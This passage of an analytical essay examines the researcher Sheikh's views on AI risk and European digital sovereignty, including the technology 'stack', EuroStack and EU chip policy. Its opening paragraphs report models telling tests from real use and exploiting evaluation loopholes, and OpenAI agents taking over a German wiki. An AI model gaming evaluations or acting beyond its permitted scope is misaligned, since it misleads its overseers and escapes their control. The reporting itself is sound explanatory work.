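The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026 by Bengio and colleagues, describes "loss of control" as scenarios where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. According to the report, current systems lack the capabilities for this but are improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. Experts disagree widely about how likely such scenarios are. These findings are the report's, not Sheikh's.

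Bengio and colleagues also report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations. Developers could therefore miss a dangerous capability before they release a model. A model that exploits a loophole achieves what the test measures but not what its makers wanted, which is the King Midas problem on a small scale. Distinguishing tests from real use is more worrying, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test can mislead the people who check it, even if it hates no one and doesn't equal people at everything.

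Incidents have also occurred outside the laboratory. In September 2026 OpenAI said that it was changing how it decides when to disclose cases of its agents going rogue, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits it needs new rules for rogue AI incidents* (2026). Reports had emerged that a swarm of the company's agents had taken over a German wiki months before the public learned of a much larger breach involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI wrote that it was "past time" to set standards for sharing "misalignment incidents".

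The agents' takeover of a wiki weakens the argument about distraction, although it is far less serious than the loss of control that Bengio and colleagues describe and is not evidence that the agents had malign intentions. In 2021 the authors could contrast speculation about machines escaping control with real harm from existing software, but by 2026 a leading developer needed rules for reporting what its own agents had done.

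### What Sheikh has said alone

Sheikh's own statements are mostly about present uses of AI. In September 2019, while the WRR was working on its report, he spoke to a committee of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament. According to the transcript, *Parlementair onderzoek digitale toekomst* (Tweede Kamer, 2019), he was concerned that algorithms for mortgages and police work could exclude or disadvantage certain groups, partly because of bad data. He also warned that cheap facial recognition could quickly turn public space into something like a police state. He mentioned calls for a ban but did not say whether he supported one.

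In March 2023, Sheikh, a researcher at the WRR, repeated one of the report's arguments in a magazine article about whether computers could take over scientific work. He said that people had thought ten years earlier that self-driving cars were two years away, and that they still thought so. He said the cars did well in a controlled environment, but "things get more complex when a duck suddenly crosses the road". Driverless taxis are now an ordinary service in several American cities, which weakens his example.

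That same month, Elon Musk and many AI researchers signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In May, Sheikh told de Jong for VU Magazine that the disruptive impact of technologies like ChatGPT was "more evident than ever before" and that the Netherlands had to act now, by which he meant preparing for AI. He did not mention the pause.

He gave a lecture in Twente that October. The University of Twente's announcement, *Artificial intelligence beyond the hype* (2023), asks how useful six months of reflection would be and says Sheikh will debunk "sci-fi scenarios". The organisers wrote that description, and it does not include his answer.

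Sheikh spoke most directly about machines and people at a congress in The Hague in April 2026. According to Publique's *The yin and yang of human and artificial intelligence*, he said that people should stop behaving as if AI were "gradually taking over from humans". "We are simply building a different kind of infrastructure," he added. He said that ChatGPT still picks the statistically most likely next word. Because it now works with very long texts, its output looks as if someone has thought it through, "but it is simply statistics".

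This is a useful warning against treating a chatbot as a person, but it is little help in judging what AI can do. A system that produces one word at a time can still write a working program or finish a freelance project. Marcus and Davis's point about credulity applies here too: if a machine can do a task without humanlike intelligence, its lack of that intelligence does not limit its effects.

Publique also reports that Sheikh refuses to endorse "the standard doom narrative". According to the reporter, he thinks people wrongly see AI as an imitation of a human, which is like seeing a car as a faster bicycle. He regards AI as a new kind of entity that people must socialise, align with human goals and keep in check. This is close to value alignment, but the wording is the reporter's, and it is unclear which "doom narrative" Sheikh meant. The article is mostly about creativity, skills and live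 events.

Sheikh does not estimate the risk of human extinction, give a date for AGI or take a position on a pause in either the 2023 interview or the 2026 article. This is not evidence that he considers the danger small, because the conversations were about other subjects.

In The Hague, Sheikh expressed a different worry about control. As an example of automation bias, he cited people who have driven into a ravine because they were following their navigation system's directions. He warned of a world that functions excellently but that nobody understands any more. In the first full International AI Safety Report, Bengio describes a "passive" loss of control, in which people hand over important decisions to AI and stop checking them because they trust it too much. Sheikh was describing the same habit, though he did not use that term or predict a catastrophe.

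## Why does Sheikh treat dependence on foreign technology as a risk?

Sheikh worries that a state which imports its digital technology gives the suppliers and their governments a way to spy on it, cut it off or set its rules. *Geo-economie*, his slides for a masterclass on geopolitics and freight transport, lists the "panopticon effect" and the "chokepoint effect" among the key concepts of a world where states use the economy as a weapon. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman describe both effects. A state that controls a hub in a network can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or block others from using it (the chokepoint effect). The United States, for example, can shut a country out of much of world trade through SWIFT, the system that banks use to exchange payment messages.

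### Positioning, the fifth task

The last of the five tasks in *Mission AI* is positioning, which concerns a country's competitiveness and security in the world. Sheikh and his co-authors judged countries by their research, data, hardware, companies and government support, and found the United States and China strong on every measure. The EU could match the United States in fundamental research but had no large technology platforms of its own.

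Many governments spoke of a race to lead in AI. The authors objected that a race has one winner and one finishing line, whereas countries can profit from AI that others invented and can specialise in different uses. They also denied that a country must sacrifice privacy or other rights to keep up, pointing out that safety rules made people more willing to use cars. No government has managed to keep a system technology within its borders. The authors thought it quite possible that American bans on selling advanced chips to China would only push China to build its own chip industry.

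They concede that the idea of a race fits military power better, because one army's advantage is another's disadvantage. The idea also fits dependence better than they allow. People everywhere may benefit from an American cloud service, but the power to switch it off stays in the United States.

Sheikh and his co-authors explain why states find it hard to agree on a ban on autonomous weapons. Negotiators struggle even to define the weapon, because autonomy depends on which tasks the machine performs, what role a human keeps and how complex the machine's decisions are. A drone that recognises a face to deliver a parcel uses almost the same software as one that recognises a face to shoot someone. When they wrote, no major military power had backed a complete ban.

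The authors think these weapons get too much attention compared with other threats. One of those threats is "information war", in which states and other groups manipulate people through digital media. AI can help them choose targets, imitate people in conversation and produce deepfakes, which are falsified images or recordings. The authors cite Oxford researchers who counted 28 countries running disinformation operations in 2017 and 70 in 2020. One of their main examples is the campaign by Islamic State, though they acknowledge that people did much of the manipulation there, while algorithms helped the messages go viral.

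Another risk is "digital dictatorship", which means using digital technology to monitor and control a population. The East German secret police needed a huge network of informants, but a government with cameras and algorithms can watch far more people for less money. China and Russia also export their methods. In Venezuela, the Chinese company ZTE had a contract for a national identity card, a payment system and a database of citizens. Western companies take part too. According to Amnesty International, the Dutch company Noldus supplied China's Ministry of Public Security with software that analyses facial expressions.

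To address much of this, Sheikh and his co-authors propose "AI diplomacy", an integrated policy of cooperation on research, commercial projects, legislation, ethical guidelines and technical standards. They cite Airbus and the satellite navigation system Galileo as proof that European countries can catch up together from a weak position. On standards, Sheikh told RvA that "whoever sets the standards organises power", and gave the example that a standard for smart cameras determines which data they store. Similarly, Chinese companies proposed surveillance standards to a United Nations agency, and these exactly matched one of ZTE's own products, a "smart" traffic light.

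### The stack

In his own 2022 paper on European digital sovereignty, Sheikh defines the term as "Europe's ability to act independently in the digital world", a definition he takes from a European Parliament briefing.

Engineers use "stack" for the layers of technology that together make a product work. The theorist Benjamin Bratton applied the term to world politics. Since the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, states have divided the world horizontally, into territories with borders. Cables, clouds and platforms form vertical layers that cross those borders, so a foreign company can control a layer of technology inside a country without an invasion. Bratton's layers include the city and the user. Sheikh wanted to estimate what the EU can do, so he chose seven layers that are closer to the way industry divides the work.

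| Layer, from the bottom up | What it contains | Leading players in 2022 | The EU's position in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Lithium, cobalt, rare earth metals | China | Has reserves but mines little |
| Chips | Design, chipmaking machines, production | United States, Taiwan, South Korea | 9% of production, down from 24% in 1990; leads in chipmaking machines |
| Networks | Telecoms equipment, undersea cables, satellites | China, United States, EU | Strong |
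| Cloud | Data centres that rent out computing power | United States | Very weak |
| Intelligence | AI algorithms and data | United States, China | Strong in research, weaker in data and companies |
| Applications | Search engines, social networks, online shops | United States, then China | Very weak |
| Connected devices | Cars, cameras, drones, thermostats | United States, China | Promising, because of its manufacturers |

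Sheikh concludes that the EU is a major player in some layers and a minor one in others, and that its policy should differ accordingly. For instance, it should support strong companies in networks and protect chipmakers from hostile takeovers. In the cloud and applications layers, it needs more ambitious joint projects, but these would take years, so for now regulation is its best way to influence foreign companies.

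His assessment relies mostly on market shares and lists of leading companies, and he says a fuller account would need more research. Some of the grades are debatable. For example, he rates the EU's position in the resources layer as relatively good but declining, which is generous given how heavily he says the EU depends on foreign mines.

### One AI service, from top to bottom

Suppose a Dutch hospital uses an AI service that listens to consultations and writes the doctor's notes. Sheikh's layers show whom the hospital would depend on, though the example is not his.

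The doctor speaks into a phone, probably an American or Asian one. The app may come from a Dutch start-up, but it sends the recording to a language model that was most likely made by an American company. The model runs in a data centre that may belong to Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which together held almost two-thirds of the world's cloud market in 2021. Even if the data centre is in the Netherlands, its owner is still subject to American law.

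The recording may travel there over equipment from Nokia or Ericsson, the Finnish and Swedish competitors of China's Huawei. Europe depends least on others for this part of the journey. The model needs specialised chips, which an American company such as Nvidia designs and TSMC in Taiwan produces. TSMC needs machines from the Dutch company ASML. At the bottom of the supply chain are metals that come largely from China, which produced 60% of the world's rare earths in 2021. During a dispute with Japan in 2010, China blocked exports of certain metals, and Japanese and American electronics companies felt the effects immediately.

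Losing access to some of these technologies would cause problems sooner than losing others. If the cloud provider cut off access, the notes would stop within minutes. An embargo on chips would matter once the servers needed replacing or the hospital wanted a better model, and a shortage of metals would take even longer to affect the doctor. Sheikh does not rank the layers by speed, but he calls the cloud the "Achilles heel" of European digital sovereignty.

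### Why his concern has grown

In 2022 Sheikh knew that Europe relied on American AI chips but saw "no reason for concern" about access to them. *Mission AI* explains that this was because Europe and the United States were friends. In his paper, Sheikh also acknowledged that it was still largely unclear how much digital technology matters to sovereignty. Russia had just invaded Ukraine with conventional forces, although drones and disinformation played a part.

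Sheikh's *Atlas van de digitale wereld* (2024), a short book for general readers, uses the stack to map where the Netherlands and the EU stood. The WRR's broader report *Nederland in een Fragmenterende Wereldorde* (2024), which Sheikh co-wrote, concludes that the Netherlands can no longer simply go along with international relations that happen to suit it. The world is fragmenting in who holds power, where they exercise it and how they see the world. As a result, Dutch governments will more often have to choose between values, prosperity and resilience (the ability to withstand threats and shocks).

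The Dutch cabinet largely agreed with the analysis but warned against too much pessimism. Sheikh and his colleague Ruth Mampuys presented the English edition in Brussels in September 2025, according to WRR's *Book presentation Navigating a Fragmenting World Order*. By then, the policies of Donald Trump's second term had unsettled governments worldwide.

The change in Washington also altered Sheikh's account. In 2022 he had been reassured that the United States was a friendly supplier, but it had since become a source of pressure. *De geopolitiek van digitalisering*, his slides for a talk in June 2025, divides the history of digitalisation into three phases. People first associated it with economic opportunity and political freedom, then noticed the harm it did to society, and now worry about digital sovereignty. A slide titled "Trump shock" quotes Vice President J.D. Vance, who said his government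 planned to keep the United States the leader in AI and would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies.

According to the same slides, Europe imports 80% of its digital infrastructure. Sheikh calls the situation bad but not hopeless, and offers a possible answer in EuroStack, a proposal to build up European technology in every layer. He takes part in the project, so he is an advocate here as well as an analyst. EuroStack's tools include a European Sovereign Technology Fund and government procurement, which would give European suppliers their first large customers.

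### Cost, protectionism and doubts about feasibility

Sheikh acknowledges two serious obstacles to EuroStack, the need for political unity and the strain on public budgets. He replies that Europe has never really tried, and that it has achieved greater ideals before. His first point is fair, but it does not settle where the money should come from. In his interview with RvA, he said more directly that reducing dependence on American technology requires Europe to invest its own money, and that new data centres can conflict with its climate goals. He thinks Europe neglected resilience for decades and must now pay to catch up.

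Another objection is that such a policy protects European companies from competition. Sheikh treats this as a dilemma in the 2022 paper. The governments of France and Germany wanted Siemens and Alstom to merge their rail businesses so that they could compete with a large Chinese rival, but the European Commission ruled that the merged company would be too powerful in Europe. Gaia-X, a European project for sharing data in the cloud, had the opposite problem. It admitted Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei and other foreign companies, and critics feared that these would hold back the European businesses it was supposed to help.

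A trading country has reason to be careful with protectionism. Gaastra (2026), writing in the Dutch economics journal *ESB*, notes that the volume of world trade grew by 18% between 2014 and 2024, and that Dutch prosperity depends heavily on trade. Sheikh wants Europe to have enough capacity of its own that a supplier cannot easily use Europe's dependence as leverage, but he does not propose ending trade.

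In August 2026, the WRR published *Strategic Action*, a report on the economic side of the question. The WRR's announcement, *Geoeconomics requires rebalancing trade and boosting innovation* (2026), names no authors and does not connect the report with Sheikh, so the conclusions are the council's. They bear on the same objections. The council argues that subsidies for innovation will fail if state support and other factors keep Chinese products more than 30% cheaper than European ones. It therefore also wants a different trade policy.

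The council also recommends that European governments buy cloud services jointly, because separate contracts favour the large American providers, according to IO+'s *Free market has become geopolitical, and Europe is falling behind* (2026). IO+ adds that the council's approach could raise prices and provoke retaliation. But waiting is risky too, because lost production capacity is hard to rebuild.

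Some supporters of digital sovereignty doubt that Europe can build everything it wants. Allen, in *A Blueprint for a European Digital Sovereignty Strategy* (2026), warns against "illusions of grandeur". Allen thinks Europe probably can't achieve such ambitions and would be no more sovereign if it did, but that a narrowly focused strategy could succeed. Sheikh's own paper partly supports this view, since he rates Europe's chances of creating global companies in the cloud and applications layers as poor without far more joint effort and capital. That judgement is hard to reconcile with a plan for every layer, unless "European" means a usable alternative in an emergency rather than a rival to Amazon.

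### EU policy in November 2026

By November 2026 the EU was planning AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres. Projects on this scale need money and joint decisions. IO+ concludes from the WRR's August report that the EU is short of both, because member states hold on to their national powers and the EU has too little budget and authority to run its own industrial policy.

The gigafactories address the cloud layer, where Sheikh found Europe weakest. But they will most likely run on American-designed chips, which would leave Europe dependent in the layer below, chips. The EU's earlier Chips Act shows how hard it is to expand chip production in Europe. It aimed to double Europe's share of production to 20%, and in 2022 Sheikh cited Intel's planned factory in Germany as an apparent early success, but Intel dropped the plan in 2025.

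### Does rival capacity get in the way of cooperation on safety?

Countries that compete to build AI may share less of what they know about its dangers. The dilemmas in Sheikh's 2022 paper concern environmental and privacy standards, regulation and free competition, and do not include this problem. *Mission AI* comes closer to it by citing Nick Bostrom's warning that whoever "squanders the least effort on safety" wins a tight race.

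Sheikh and his co-authors accept that such tensions exist but answer that people buy technology they trust, so safety can be a competitive advantage. This argument is about customers and doesn't address Bostrom's worry that developers will skip precautions before anyone knows a system is dangerous, in which case a loss of trust would come too late. Writing alone in 2022, Sheikh found the commercial argument plausible for cars and power stations but questioned whether it holds in digital markets, where the first company to enter may win most of the customers.

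In the June 2025 talk, he recommended building European capacity and forming new partnerships with other countries. One of his examples was the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries launched in 2023 to promote safe and trustworthy AI. Another was South Korea, which is developing its own AI model trained on Korean data and expanding its partnerships on AI governance with nonaligned countries.
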